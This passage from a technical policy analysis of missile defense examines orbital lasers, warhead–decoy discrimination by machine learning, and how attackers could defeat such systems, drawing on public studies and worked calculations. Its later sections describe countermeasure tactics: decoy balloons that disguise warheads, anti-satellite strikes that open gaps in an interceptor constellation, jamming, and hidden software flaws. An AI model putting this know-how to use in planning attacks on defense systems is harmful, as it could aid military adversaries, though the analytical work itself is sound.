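| 20 megawatts | 3,000 km | 2.1 seconds | 32 |

These figures overstate the laser's performance because they assume that the beam never wobbles and that all its light falls evenly inside the circle. Weak beams may also do worse than the table shows. Carter noted that 10 kilojoules per square cm would probably not damage a missile at all if it were delivered over several minutes.

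A 20-megawatt laser would be effective against a salvo because it could destroy ten missiles from 3,000 km away in about half a minute. Carter estimated that 40 satellites would keep at least one within that distance of every Soviet ICBM field. So roughly 40 lasers might stop ten Hwasong-18s, a task that would take 36,000 interceptors by the American Physical Society's calculation. Against a hundred missiles launched together from one area, the defender would need about 160 lasers. Time spent deciding whether to fire would also reduce the number of missiles destroyed much less than it does with interceptors. If the 30 seconds of decision time were eliminated, one laser could destroy 41 missiles from 3,000 km instead of 32.

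However, the absentee ratio also applies to lasers. The defender could use weaker lasers at closer range, since destroying a missile from 1,000 km away takes only a ninth of the energy. But Carter's figures imply that the defender would then need about 400 satellites instead of 40, so the total laser power in orbit would be about the same.

### Mirrors, pointing and heat

The mirror's surface has to be accurate to a fraction of a wavelength, even while the beam heats it and the machinery shakes it. *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* (Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, 1987) put the limit at about 8 meters for a single telescope that could turn quickly between targets. Anything larger would have to combine several smaller telescopes so precisely that they acted as one.

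Pointing the laser is at least as hard. A wobble of a tenth of a microradian moves the spot by 10 cm at 1,000 km and by 30 cm at 3,000 km, and the missile travels several kilometers while the laser burns through it. The exhaust makes a missile easy to detect, but it is a poor aiming point because it is much larger than the spot. According to Carter, an infrared telescope with a 5-meter mirror could locate a missile only to within about a microradian, or 3 meters at 3,000 km. The defense would therefore need a second, weaker laser to light up the missile's body, and a telescope about as large as the main mirror to see the reflection.

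An electric laser also produces a lot of waste heat. If it turned 20% of its electricity into light, a 20-megawatt laser would draw 100 megawatts and give off 80 megawatts of heat. A radiator at room temperature sheds less than half a kilowatt per square meter, so it would need to cover about 17 hectares. But the satellite could absorb the heat by boiling water instead. Destroying ten missiles from 3,000 km would produce about 1.7 gigajoules of heat, enough to boil away 650 kg. The steam would then have to escape without shaking the mirror. *State of the Art and Evolution of High Energy Laser Weapons*, a Defense Intelligence Agency paper from about 2009, suggested that energy storage and waste heat might be the main limits on a laser in orbit.

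Chemical lasers get their energy from burning fuel and carry much of the heat away in their exhaust, but the fuel is heavy. Carter calculated that enough fuel to destroy 1,000 Soviet missiles would weigh about 10,000 tons, including the fuel on satellites that would be out of range, and would take 670 space shuttle flights to launch. Starship could launch it in about 100 flights if it carries the 100 tons per flight that Musk promises. For ten missiles, the fuel would weigh about 100 tons. Launch capacity is therefore a much weaker objection to chemical lasers than it was in 1984.

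The defender could also leave the lasers on the ground, where power and cooling are easy to supply, and bounce their beams off mirrors in orbit. In Carter's version, only about a tenth of the light would reach the missile, so each laser would need 400 megawatts. Clouds could also block the beams, but Bloembergen and colleagues estimated that five sites in separate weather regions would give a 99.7% chance of clear sky over at least one.

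### What the studies of 1984 and 1987 concluded

Carter designed a hypothetical defense to see how well it would work. Its satellites carried 20-megawatt chemical lasers with 10-meter mirrors and had to stop 1,400 Soviet missiles launched at once. The lasers' wavelength was 2.7 micrometers, longer than in the example above, so their spots were wider. The table shows how many satellites the defense would need when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

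| Case | Laser satellites needed |
|---|---|
| 1,400 missiles with a three-minute boost phase | 160 |
| Twice as many missiles | 320 |
| All missiles based in one region | 500 |
| Missiles six times as hard to burn through | 960 |
| Missiles that burn out in about a minute | 800 to 1,600 |
| Lasers 100 times as bright | 20 to 30 |

Carter concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defense was too remote a prospect to be the basis for public expectations or national policy. Even with a powerful enough laser, designers would still have to build a system that could survive attack and that the Soviet Union could not defeat more cheaply. Carter was less dismissive of partial defenses, whose value depended on disputed ideas about nuclear strategy.

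The 1987 study looked more closely at the devices. Bloembergen and colleagues found that most of the crucial parts had to improve by several factors of ten, and that all of them had to improve together. They estimated that just learning whether such weapons could work would take a decade or more of intensive research.

The study overstated one of these gaps. Its summary implied that chemical lasers needed about 100 times more power, although one had already exceeded a megawatt. In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), Bloembergen and Patel, who had led the study, corrected the factor to 20 and blamed the error on changes in classification rules. Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, thought existing lasers were within a factor of three of being useful against the missiles of the time, if the defense used many small lasers in low orbits. Bloembergen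 and Patel replied that satellites in low orbits would be harder to protect, and that the megawatt laser's design could not be scaled up much further.

Canavan's case was better than the original summary suggested, but it assumed that Soviet missiles would not change. The defense would have taken many years to build, and the Soviet Union could have modified its missiles in that time.

### The lasers that exist

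American military lasers have since become more practical, but the ones in service are much weaker than the megawatt chemical laser of the 1980s. In 2024, the Army sent lasers of 10 to 50 kilowatts to the Middle East to use against aerial targets at short range. The Navy was putting a 60-kilowatt laser on some destroyers. According to the American Physical Society, it can destroy only fairly soft targets nearby, such as rubber dinghies. The Army was also developing lasers of 100 to 300 kilowatts. A 20-megawatt laser would be nearly 70 times as powerful as the strongest of those.

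The laser carried on a Boeing 747 came closer to deployment than any other boost-phase laser. It shot down a short-range missile in a 2010 test, and the Pentagon ended the program the next year. Its planned power was 3 megawatts. The American Physical Society estimates that a well-focused laser of that power could disable a solid-propellant ICBM from about 300 km away, or a liquid-propellant one from 600 km, by holding its beam on the missile for 5 to 20 seconds. The diffraction formula gives a similar result, between 10 and 11 seconds to destroy a solid-propellant missile 300 km away with the aircraft's 1.5-meter mirror and a wavelength of 1.3 micrometers.

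That range would let an aircraft stay 100 km outside North Korean airspace. Even so, the American Physical Society reports wide agreement that no boost-phase laser, on an aircraft or in orbit, will be feasible within 15 years. It cites a 2020 source for this, so the forecast can't reflect any effect AI has had on research since then. The forecast is good evidence of how far lasers were from being feasible in 2020, but less so of how fast they might improve.

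### Particle beams and X-ray lasers

A particle beam fires atoms at a quarter of the speed of light or more. They penetrate several centimeters into a missile and could disable its electronics without burning through anything. The atoms have to be neutral, because the Earth's magnetic field would bend a charged beam. Even very thin air strips electrons from the atoms, which leaves them charged, so the beam works only at high altitudes. Carter put the lowest usable altitude at 160 km, and Bloembergen and colleagues put it at 120 km. On Carter's figure, the defense would have only about ten seconds to shoot at a missile that burned out at 200 km, and it could not hit one that burned out at 80 km.

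SDI's bomb-powered X-ray laser had a similar problem. It would deliver all its energy in one pulse, so it would not have to dwell on its target. But air also stops X-rays, and Carter assumed that missiles below about 80 km would be safe. A defense based in low orbit would need roughly one nuclear device for each Soviet missile, which would make it easy to exhaust.

### Shielding, spinning and shorter burns

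An attacker can make its missiles harder to burn through. According to Carter, adding a gram of heat-shield material per square centimeter would roughly triple the laser energy needed. Spinning the missile could triple it again, because each part of the skin would face the laser only about a third of the time. Spinning would help less against a very bright laser. If a missile turned once per second, a laser that could follow one spot on its skin and burn through in a quarter of a second could finish before that spot rotated out of view.

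The shielding reduces the number of warheads a missile can carry. On the American MX missile, which carried ten warheads, it would have weighed more than a ton and displaced several of them. Canavan estimated that shielded missiles could carry only 30% to 50% of their usual number of warheads. Bloembergen and Patel assumed thinner shielding and estimated 60% to 70%. A laser defense might therefore reduce the number of warheads on such missiles by a third or more even if it never fired, though the attacker could build more missiles to compensate.

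If shielding and spinning together raised a missile's hardness sixfold, to 60 kilojoules per square centimeter, the 20-megawatt laser in the example would take almost 13 seconds to destroy the missile from 3,000 km. The laser could then stop only seven missiles, rather than 32, in 100 seconds.

Fast-burning boosters would make lasers less effective too, but they would affect interceptors more. Against a missile that burned for 50 seconds, a laser that was ready to fire after 25 would have about 20 seconds of useful firing time. In that time it could destroy six unshielded missiles from 3,000 km away, whereas Wright's interceptor could not reach any. If the missiles were shielded and spinning, the laser could stop only one.

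### Where faster research would help

Diffraction limits how small a spot any laser design can produce, and better software can't reduce the energy it takes to break a missile. To match the 20-megawatt laser at 3,000 km, a 1-megawatt laser of the same wavelength would need a mirror about 45 meters across. But designers can choose a shorter wavelength, and the energy the laser must emit falls with the square of the wavelength. Canavan calculated that a 4-megawatt visible-light laser with a 4-meter mirror would do about as well as a 20-megawatt chemical laser with a 10-meter mirror.

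AI-accelerated research could plausibly help most with beam control. When several lasers are combined with their waves exactly in step, the brightness of the beam grows with the square of their number, so ten lasers make a beam 100 times as bright as one. Keeping the waves in step depends heavily on fast sensing and computing, and so does controlling mirrors that change shape to correct the beam. Bloembergen and colleagues expected large mirrors to need 10,000 to 100,000 small actuators, when the equipment then on the market could control several hundred.

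Materials and cooling are also reasonable targets for AI. The best mirror coatings in 1987 absorbed less than a ten-thousandth of the light that hit them, and a coating that absorbed a tenth as much would need a tenth of the cooling. Making the laser more efficient would help even more. Going from 20% to 40% would cut the waste heat of a 20-megawatt laser from 80 megawatts to 30. Simulations can guide much of this work, but small flaws and dust can ruin a coating under an intense beam, so engineers would have to test the actual coatings at full power.

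In principle, lasers could gain more from AI than orbiting interceptors could, because their main obstacles are engineering problems rather than the few minutes a missile burns. But lasers are also much further from being ready. Pimpale expects research to end up waiting for experiments, and with lasers that could happen early, since nobody can test a mirror under a 20-megawatt beam until someone has built a 20-megawatt laser.

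## Checking whether sensors can tell warheads from decoys

A midcourse defense such as GMD has far more time than a boost-phase one, but it has to work out which approaching objects are warheads. Lamb and Grego, who led the American Physical Society's study, write in *Golden Dome* (2025) that this problem, called discrimination, remains unsolved and that the Pentagon has made little progress on it. According to Wright, moving the interceptors into orbit doesn't solve it. Even Booz Allen, when it promoted Brilliant Swarms, said that current American defenses were not designed for missiles with sophisticated decoys.

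Machine learning can tell warheads from decoys only if the two differ in the sensors' data. If they do, it looks well suited to the task, because it is very good at sorting objects by faint patterns in noisy data.

### What sensors can measure in space

A 1 kg balloon follows the same path as a 500 kg warhead released at the same velocity. Gravity pulls harder on the warhead in proportion to its mass, but the warhead also needs proportionally more force to change its motion, so the two effects cancel. Sunlight pushes a three-meter balloon off course by about 20 meters in 20 minutes, but a 2 cm per second difference in release speed would move it about as far.

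The American Physical Society notes that the missile's last stage, pieces of insulation and other discarded parts also travel with the warheads and decoys.

Radar measures distance much better than direction. A radar that uses a 1-gigahertz band of frequencies can separate features 15 cm apart along its line of sight, so it can divide a two-meter object seen end-on into about 13 slices. But with a wavelength of 3 cm and an antenna 10 meters wide, its beam is about 3 km across at a distance of 1,000 km, far too wide to separate the object's features from side to side. Radar engineers get around this by using the object's rotation. As the object turns, some parts move toward the radar and others move away, which shifts the frequency of their echoes. If a warhead's nose swings toward the radar at 30 cm per second, its echo shifts by 20 cycles per second out of 10 billion. A computer can use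 these shifts to measure spin and wobble, and to build a rough image.

Warheads usually spin to stay pointed in the right direction, and most wobble a little as they spin. The defense can look for this motion, but it doesn't reveal an object's weight. The wobble of a rigid object in space depends on how its mass is distributed, so a light object can wobble exactly like a heavy one.

Infrared sensors measure how much heat an object radiates at different wavelengths, which reveals its temperature and something about its size and surface. They generally can't show its shape. At a wavelength of 10 micrometers, a telescope 1,000 km away would need a mirror about 6 meters wide to distinguish the two ends of a two-meter warhead. The telescope on GMD's kill vehicle is 20 cm wide, according to Wright. At the same wavelength, a two-meter object would appear as a single point in such a telescope until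 it was about 33 km away, which is a little over three seconds before impact at a closing speed of 10 km per second.

Tracking an object's temperature is the closest sensors come to weighing it. A 500 kg warhead holds so much heat that it would cool by only about 4°C during 20 minutes in the Earth's shadow, while a thin, empty balloon could cool by tens of degrees in a few minutes. *An Overview of Sensors for Long Range Missile Defense* reports that present sensors can distinguish a balloon from a warhead by infrared readings but not by path or shape, and that GMD appears to have relied on infrared readings in its flight tests. According to the same review, an attacker can alter those readings by heating or cooling the balloon.

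### How an attacker can hide the difference

*Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000) makes the most detailed public case that an attacker could defeat all of these measurements. The eleven physicists and engineers who wrote it, brought together by the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the planned system that later became GMD.

The most obvious decoy is a lightweight copy of the warhead. The US put such decoys on some of its Titan ICBMs in the 1960s, and Bloembergen and colleagues estimated in 1987 that one might weigh only a few kilograms. A good copy has to match the warhead's shape, radar reflection, spin, wobble and temperature. If the defense finds one reliable difference, it can rule out every copy.

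An attacker can make every decoy slightly different from the warhead and from the other decoys, a tactic Sessler and colleagues call signature diversity. The warhead then no longer stands out as the one unusual object, and the defender knows only roughly what readings to expect from a warhead.

The attacker can also disguise the warhead as a decoy, a tactic called anti-simulation. For example, the warhead could travel inside a metal-coated balloon, among many similar balloons that are empty. Radar can't penetrate the metal, so the decoys only have to look like balloons, which are much easier to imitate than warheads. Defenses that face hundreds of objects also save time by quickly discarding anything that looks nothing like a warhead, and in this case they could discard the real one.

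A warhead inside a balloon would tend to warm the balloon and might also affect how it moved. Sessler and colleagues concluded that an attacker could mask both effects, because it also controls the temperature and motion of the empty balloons. They thought one missile could release 50 or more balloons.

In one example, ten missiles release two warheads and 500 decoys, and the defense has 250 interceptors. If the defense can't tell the warheads from the decoys, it has slightly less than a 50% chance of stopping each warhead and less than a 25% chance of stopping both, even if every interceptor hits what it aims at.

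The 44 interceptors the US has now would run out much sooner. If one missile released a warhead and 20 convincing decoys, GMD could fire two interceptors at each object and have two left. With a kill probability of 55% per interceptor, it would have an 80% chance of destroying the warhead. If two such missiles arrived together, GMD could fire only one interceptor at each object, and its chance of destroying both warheads would be 30%.

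### How the Pentagon replied

According to StrategyPage's *Strategic Weapons* (2000), the Pentagon responded in July 2000 that its critics had not seen enough of the data to judge the system. It also argued that a decoy can imitate some of a warhead's traits, such as heat, speed, size or radar reflection, but not all of them unless it has the size and weight of a real warhead.

This is a good argument against lightweight copies, since a missile can carry very few decoys that weigh as much as a warhead. But a decoy only has to match the traits the defense can measure, and none of the sensors described above measures weight directly. The argument is even weaker when the warhead is disguised, because the decoys then only have to match the disguise.

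Officials also doubted that the enemies that most worried the US could build good decoys soon, Boese reported in *Study Casts Doubt on Boost-Phase Missile Defense*. But American intelligence agencies had written in a 1999 estimate, which Sessler and colleagues quote, that countries such as North Korea and Iran could have simple countermeasures, including balloons, by the time they flight-tested their missiles. The agencies also thought that Russia and China had developed many countermeasures and would probably be willing to sell the technology.

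In the Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*, a member of the *Countermeasures* group explained that the group assumed a country able to build a long-range missile would be about equally capable of building countermeasures. The group reasoned that because a country can develop countermeasures out of sight, the US would have to plan for any that country was capable of building, whether or not anyone had seen them. Supporters of missile defense objected that this assumption sets no limit on the attacker's skill.

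In the 1960s, NASA orbited metal-coated balloons more than three meters wide, which Sessler and colleagues consider quite similar to the decoys they have in mind. But when NASA built Echo I, a much larger balloon satellite, it had to use thicker plastic than planned so that it would inflate reliably. An attacker would probably have to rely on ground tests, because the US could watch a flight test, so some of North Korea's balloons might fail on its first attempt. Losing a few decoys would matter little, but if the warhead's own balloon failed, it would reveal which object was the warhead.

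The Pentagon's doubts seem reasonable for a new missile power's first decoys, but less so with each year of development. The doubts hardly apply to Russia or China.

Boese reported another reply, that boost-phase weapons would solve the decoy problem, but more than twenty years later the US still has none in service.

### The limit on any classifier

A classifier is a program that takes an object's measurements and labels it a warhead or a decoy. If the two are equally common, the highest accuracy that any classifier can achieve is

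½(1 + total variation distance).

Total variation distance measures how differently warheads and decoys appear to the sensors. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible readings, between the chance that a warhead's reading falls in the set and the chance that a decoy's does. It is 0 if warheads and decoys are equally likely to produce each reading, and 1 if their readings never overlap.

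Suppose a sensor can tell only whether an object looks warm or cold, and that 60% of warheads but only 20% of decoys look warm. The distance is 0.4, so the best possible accuracy is 70%. The defense achieves this by calling every warm object a warhead and every cold object a decoy, which is right for 60% of warheads and 80% of decoys.

If warheads and decoys produce the same readings, the distance is 0 and the best possible accuracy is 50%. More computing power or training data can't raise this limit, because the formula depends only on the readings. A poor classifier may be far below the limit, and AI could help a lot in closing that gap, but it can't raise the limit without new measurements.

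If warhead and decoy readings overlap because of sensor noise, the defense can measure each object many times and average the noise away, but overlap that the attacker created by deliberately making the objects vary would remain even if every measurement were perfect.

Suppose ten missiles each release one warhead and 20 decoys, and the classifier flags 95% of the warheads but also mistakes 5% of the decoys for warheads. On average, it flags 9.5 warheads and 10 of the 200 decoys, or about 20 objects. At four interceptors per object, the defense needs about 80 interceptors instead of the 840 it would need to attack everything, but 80 is still almost twice as many as the US has.

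The chance that the classifier flags all ten warheads is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is a 40% chance that the defense ignores at least one. With four shots at each flagged object, the chance of destroying all ten warheads is 39%, compared with 66% if there were no decoys. In an attack with 100 warheads, the defense would ignore five on average.

The defense could instead set the classifier to flag more doubtful objects. If the classifier's scores for warheads and decoys follow bell curves of equal width, a setting that flags 99% of warheads would also flag about 17% of decoys. The defense would then have about 43 objects to shoot at and would need more than 170 interceptors. It would still have almost a 10% chance of ignoring at least one warhead.

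A single accuracy figure can hide all of this. In the same example, a program that called every object a decoy would be right 95% of the time while missing every warhead.

Like interceptors, classifiers can fail repeatedly for the same reason. If all ten warheads are disguised the same way, a classifier that misses one may well miss all of them.

### Machine learning on simulated warheads

Many researchers have trained classifiers to recognize warheads, and much of the openly published work is Chinese. *Research progress on radar target recognition of ballistic missile* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey that covers only radar, cites more than 150 works.

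Accuracies above 95% are not unusual in this field, so the classifier in the example would be fairly ordinary by published standards. But Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ISAR Dataset for the Recognition of Conical Targets with Micro-Motion*, reported that there were no public datasets for this problem and that all the data in use came from researchers' own simulations, which would mean the published accuracies measure performance on simulated targets. They aimed to provide a shared dataset of radar images of cone-shaped objects that spin and wobble. Zhao and Xu (2024), in *Static back-scatter electric field data of four typical spatial conical targets*, released part of the underlying data, which describes how four types of cone scatter radar waves. A shared dataset lets researchers compare their methods fairly, but four types of cone are a small sample of what an attacker could build.

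Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a more ambitious test in *3-D Feature Representation via Cross Attention for Space Target Recognition*. They assume that modern decoys look identical to warheads and that any single type of radar data is therefore unreliable. Their neural network combines the strength of an object's echo, the object's profile along the line of sight, and how the echo's frequencies change over time. They tested it on simulated data covering 35 categories of warheads, decoys and debris. Combining the three types of data greatly improved accuracy, and the method remained accurate when they added noise.

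If the decoys look identical to warheads, the network has to find a difference in how they move, and in a simulation that difference comes from the researchers' assumptions, which vary. Xu, Yin and Dong (2020) assumed that decoys have weak control over their orientation, so they wobble more than warheads or even tumble. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase*, assumed that warheads and decoys both wobble steadily and only debris tumbles. A classifier that learned to detect poorly controlled decoys could score very well on the first kind of simulation but fail on the second.

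Random noise in the readings is also an easier test than an attacker, who would look for the particular changes that fool the classifier. A more convincing experiment would have one team study the classifier and redesign the decoys, have another team retrain the classifier, and then test the result on real objects in space.

The Missile Defense Agency has data that academics don't, including measurements from its own flight tests, so its software may be better than the published work suggests. DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* describes the agency's Advanced Object Classification program, which uses 37 algorithms and some machine learning to sort objects detected by the American early-warning radars. The agency has fielded one version and wants the next to have a database that it can update for new threats without sending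 the software back to the developer.

AI-accelerated research could plausibly speed up software updates, which could help if the enemy changed its decoys. But the new software would still use the same radar hardware and signals. According to Sessler and colleagues, the early-warning radars have a wavelength of about 66 cm, which is comparable to the size of a warhead's features and far too long to show much detail.

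Pimpale argues that the country with better AI could answer each new countermeasure faster than its opponent could invent another. That could be true of countermeasures that both sides can observe. But an attacker can keep its best decoys hidden until a war, when the defender would have about 20 minutes to collect data and respond.

### Adding better sensors

New measurements can raise the limit on accuracy, which algorithms can't do. The warm-or-cold reading in the earlier example allowed 70% accuracy at best. With ten different readings, each as informative as that one and all independent of each other, the limit would rise to 91%. Machine learning is good at combining many weak clues like these, which is probably the strongest case for AI in discrimination.

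However, the clues have to be independent. Ten infrared readings of the same surface mostly repeat the same information, and a metal-coated balloon hides the warhead from every radar. The attacker can also choose its disguise after the sensors are built. A new radar takes years to design and build, and its location and frequency are hard to keep secret.

Moving sensors closer to the objects would help more than observing them for longer. To distinguish the two ends of a warhead, an infrared telescope would need a 6-meter mirror at 1,000 km but only a 60 cm mirror at 100 km. A defense could launch small sensors to fly close to the objects, or put so many satellites in low orbit that some would pass nearby. These sensors could also observe the missile releasing its decoys. Sessler and colleagues thought the sensors planned in 2000 would be too far away to see the release clearly, because the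 objects would still be very close together.

AI might contribute more by making sensors cheap enough to deploy in large numbers than by analyzing data from existing sensors. But even at closer range, sensors would still measure only the outside of a sealed balloon that might contain a warhead.

### Pushing objects with a laser

A laser could test an object's mass directly. Light carries momentum, so a beam that bounces off an object gives it a small push. If the object reflects all the light, the push changes its speed by

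2 × energy / (mass × speed of light).

A 1-megawatt laser shining on a 1 kg balloon for five seconds would change its speed by about 3.3 cm per second. After ten minutes, the balloon would be 20 meters from where it would otherwise have been. The same push would move a 500 kg warhead by only 4 cm in that time. If a single laser took one second to turn from each object to the next, it could test all 210 objects in the example in 21 minutes.

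A steady beam that strong would probably burn through a thin balloon first, which would also be useful because it would damage the disguise. Short, intense pulses could produce the same push with much less energy by vaporizing a little of the surface. The object recoils as the vapor flies off, typically gaining more than a thousand times as much momentum per joule as it would from reflected light. The push in the example would then take about 5 kilojoules instead of 5 megajoules. That is about a thousandth of the energy needed to destroy a missile at 1,000 km, and the laser would have 20 minutes to deliver it instead of 100 seconds.

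If this worked, the Pentagon's argument of July 2000 would be much stronger, because a convincing decoy would have to be heavy. An attacker might respond with 50 kg decoys, which the 5-megajoule push would move 40 cm in ten minutes. The defense would then need stronger pushes or more precise tracking, but the attacker could carry far fewer decoys.

Researchers considered methods like this during SDI, but the US never deployed one. The laser still has to keep its beam on a small, wobbling object from hundreds of kilometers away, and a radar or another laser has to measure the result. AI-accelerated research could help with beam control and tracking, as it could for laser weapons. Because this method needs much less power than a laser weapon, engineers could also test a complete system much sooner.

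### Attacking every object

The defense wouldn't need to tell warheads from decoys if it had enough kill vehicles to attack every object. Sending four at each of the 210 objects in the example would take 840 kill vehicles. If each booster carried 20 small kill vehicles, 42 boosters would be enough, slightly fewer than GMD has now. The defense would then have a 66% chance of destroying all ten warheads, the same as if there were no decoys.

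This works only if the small kill vehicles perform as well as the large ones. The Multiple Kill Vehicle program, which the Pentagon canceled in 2009, had designs that weighed 10 pounds (about 4.5 kg), while Wright estimates that the sensor alone on GMD's present kill vehicle weighs about 15 kg. A lighter sensor is possible, but a telescope half as wide can detect the same faint object from only about half the distance. The kill vehicle would then have half as much time to correct its course and would need four times the acceleration to correct the same error.

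A target coasting through space is easier to intercept than one that is still boosting, because the defense can predict its path accurately. The interceptor's booster could also carry one good sensor and assign a target to each small kill vehicle. But if the warhead were inside a much larger balloon, a kill vehicle could hit the balloon and miss the warhead.

The attacker can respond by adding decoys, which probably cost much less than the kill vehicles needed to intercept them. With 50 decoys on each of the ten missiles instead of 20, the defense would need 2,040 kill vehicles on 102 boosters. That might be affordable against North Korea if AI-accelerated research made kill vehicles very light and cheap. Those improvements would come from ordinary engineering and wouldn't require knowing what the enemy's decoys look like. Developing small kill vehicles is therefore a more promising use of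 AI than improving the classifier, at least against a country with few missiles.

### Waiting for the atmosphere

The atmosphere separates light objects from heavy ones without any help from a classifier. Air slows an object at a rate of

air density × speed² / (2 × ballistic coefficient),

where the ballistic coefficient is the object's mass divided by its cross-sectional area and its drag coefficient. A 1 kg balloon three meters across has a ballistic coefficient of about 0.07 kg per square meter, while a warhead's is several thousand. At an altitude of 120 km and a speed of 7 km per second, the balloon loses about 8 meters per second of speed every second. The warhead slows tens of thousands of times less. A good radar could see the difference almost immediately, about 50 seconds before the warhead reached the ground.

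Satellites might also be able to tell warheads from decoys. In *Ballistic missile tracking in the presence of decoys*, Belfadel and Macwan (2022) studied how to identify the warhead by its speed using space-based infrared sensors, and calculated a theoretical lower limit on the estimation error.

GMD can't make much use of this. The Pentagon wanted the planned system's kill vehicle to work at altitudes down to about 130 km, but the warhead may already be below that by the time the air has clearly separated the objects. Sessler and colleagues point out that the defense would have to launch its interceptors well before then, without knowing how many objects it could rule out. It would also lose the chance to fire, see whether it had hit, and fire again. An attacker could make the choice harder by adding heavier decoys, which stay convincing for longer.

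An interceptor that works inside the atmosphere, as Sprint did in the 1970s, avoids the altitude problem but still has very little time. Suppose it launches when the warhead falls to an altitude of 100 km, averages 3 km per second, and hits the warhead at 30 km. It would have about 29 seconds to fly and could protect a circle with a radius of about 83 km. Covering the contiguous United States would take nearly 400 batteries, even if the circles fitted together without overlapping. The defense could instead protect only the largest cities, or missile silos, which are grouped in a few areas.

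Heavy decoys can follow a warhead deep into the atmosphere, but they use up a missile's payload. A missile with 100 kg to spare might carry a hundred 1 kg balloons or five 20 kg decoys. To fire four interceptors at each object, a battery would need 24 against the warhead and five heavy decoys, compared with more than 400 against the warhead and a hundred balloons in space. The atmosphere therefore greatly reduces the number of decoys a battery has to shoot at, even when it can't eliminate them all.

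Faster software would add little to this. Launching the interceptor one second earlier would let each battery protect an area about 8% larger. Launching 30 seconds earlier would more than quadruple the area, but the air would not yet have separated the light objects from the heavy ones. The defense would have to launch interceptors at objects that might be balloons, then redirect them in flight once the balloons had been identified. Cheap interceptors would make this waste more acceptable, so here too AI would probably help most by lowering the cost of production.

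## Checking how an attacker could get round the defense

Russia and China could destroy or jam parts of the defense just before an attack, or use weapons that its interceptors can't reach. The calculations so far mostly assume that the attacker does neither and sends every warhead on a ballistic missile, but Russia and China have no reason to limit themselves in this way.

### Opening a gap in the orbital layer

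A missile with a range of only 600 km can reach a satellite at an altitude of 300 km, because a rocket fired straight up climbs to about half its maximum range. Wright points out that an attacker could use such inexpensive missiles to destroy orbiting interceptors shortly before they pass over a launch site.

The attacker could get missiles through by destroying only a small part of the constellation. In Wright's better arrangement, the satellites in each orbit are 420 km apart, and each covers a circle 500 km in radius. At 40 degrees latitude, close to North Korea's missiles and China's large silo fields, these circles overlap enough that losing one satellite opens only small gaps. Losing two neighbors in the same orbit opens a hole about 600 km wide and at least 260 km long. The hole takes about half a minute to pass over a launch site, and any number of missiles can get through if they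 burn out beneath it during that time.

If the defender puts five interceptors at each point, the attacker needs ten hits instead of two, but the constellation grows to 10,000 satellites. The absentee ratio helps the attacker, who only has to destroy the few satellites within reach of the launch site.

This tactic only works if the attacker has a homing device that can hit a satellite moving at almost 8 km per second. China destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2007 test and Russia did the same in 2021, but North Korea has shown no such ability. The attacker also has to time its shots well and repeat them for each new salvo, and the shots give the US a few minutes' warning. Pimpale expects orbiting weapons to be fairly safe from a country that has just suffered a first strike, because many of its surviving launch sites would have no anti-satellite weapons and might struggle to coordinate.

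Speakers at an industry panel in November 2025 suggested making the satellites maneuverable. Wright doubts that this would work, because a large satellite can't easily outmaneuver a small homing weapon. For example, a 2,490 kg satellite can use about 84 kg of propellant to change its velocity by 100 meters per second. If it does this three minutes before impact, it will be 18 km from where it would have been. A 50 kg kill vehicle can correct for the 18 km in its last minute with about 5 kg of propellant.

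Spare satellites help only if they are already in the right place, because a replacement launched from the ground would arrive long after the gap had closed. Adding one spare at each of Wright's 2,000 points takes 2,000 more satellites, but the attacker needs only two more hits to open the same gap.

The defender could also use escorts, which would shoot down anything that climbed toward the other satellites. The interceptors could do this themselves, but each works only once, so one fired at a cheap rocket can't be used against an ICBM. A laser could fire repeatedly. By the diffraction formula, a 300-kilowatt laser with a one-meter mirror would need about 16 seconds to burn through a missile's skin 100 km away, and an anti-satellite weapon's sensor is probably much more fragile than a missile's skin. A laser escort would therefore be far easier to build than a laser that destroys ICBMs from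 3,000 km, and it may be the best defense against attacks on the constellation.

AI-accelerated research would help the defender most by making spares and escorts cheap. It would also help the attacker develop homing guidance, which matters most for a country like North Korea that has rockets but no experience of hitting satellites.

### Radars, communications and software

An attacker would also have good reason to hit the radars, as it would have had with Safeguard. They are large, they can't move, and there are few of them. Cruise missiles could reach them without having to get past the interceptors meant for ICBMs.

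Early-warning satellites are harder to destroy because they orbit 36,000 km up, but the Soviet Union planned a weapon to reach almost that altitude. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* describes the project, Naryad-V, which would have put anti-satellite interceptors on converted ICBMs. An attacker could also use ground-based lasers to blind sensors in lower orbits just before launching its missiles. Pimpale notes that designers expect this and build the tracking network to work with a few satellites blinded.

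A nuclear explosion in space would do wider damage. In 1962, an American test 400 km above the Pacific created a belt of radiation that disabled several satellites over the following months. Radiation damage of this kind would be too slow to help missiles launched minutes after the explosion, but it could weaken a constellation before a later attack.

A cheaper option for the attacker is to jam the interceptors' communications. Wright warns that local jamming could be highly disruptive, because the interceptors depend on messages from other satellites and from each other. Brilliant Pebbles was meant to avoid this weakness by having each interceptor find and chase a missile alone, and AI could make this more practical. But an interceptor that has lost contact with its commanders must either hold its fire or determine without human input whether a rising rocket is an attack.

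Software flaws could be worse than jamming because every interceptor of one type runs the same code. In May 1987, the Soviet Union lost Skif-DM, a prototype for an orbiting laser weapon, because a software error in its guidance system kept it from reaching orbit. An enemy who found an error like that in American interceptors could keep it secret until a war. Either side can use AI to search for such errors. The defender owns the code and can search it for years before a war, while the attacker first has to steal a copy or get into a closed network. However, the attacker needs to find only one serious flaw that the defender missed.

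### Weapons that avoid the interceptors

| Weapon | What it avoids | What might still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic glide vehicle | Interceptors that work only in space | Boost-phase weapons, and interceptors near the target |
| Weapon sent through orbit | Radars and interceptors placed to cover northern routes | Boost-phase weapons, and terminal defenses |
| Cruise missile, including Burevestnik | Every layer built against ballistic missiles | Fighters and air defenses |
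| Bomber | Every layer built against ballistic missiles | Fighters and air defenses |
| Poseidon torpedo | Every missile defense | Sonar and anti-submarine weapons |

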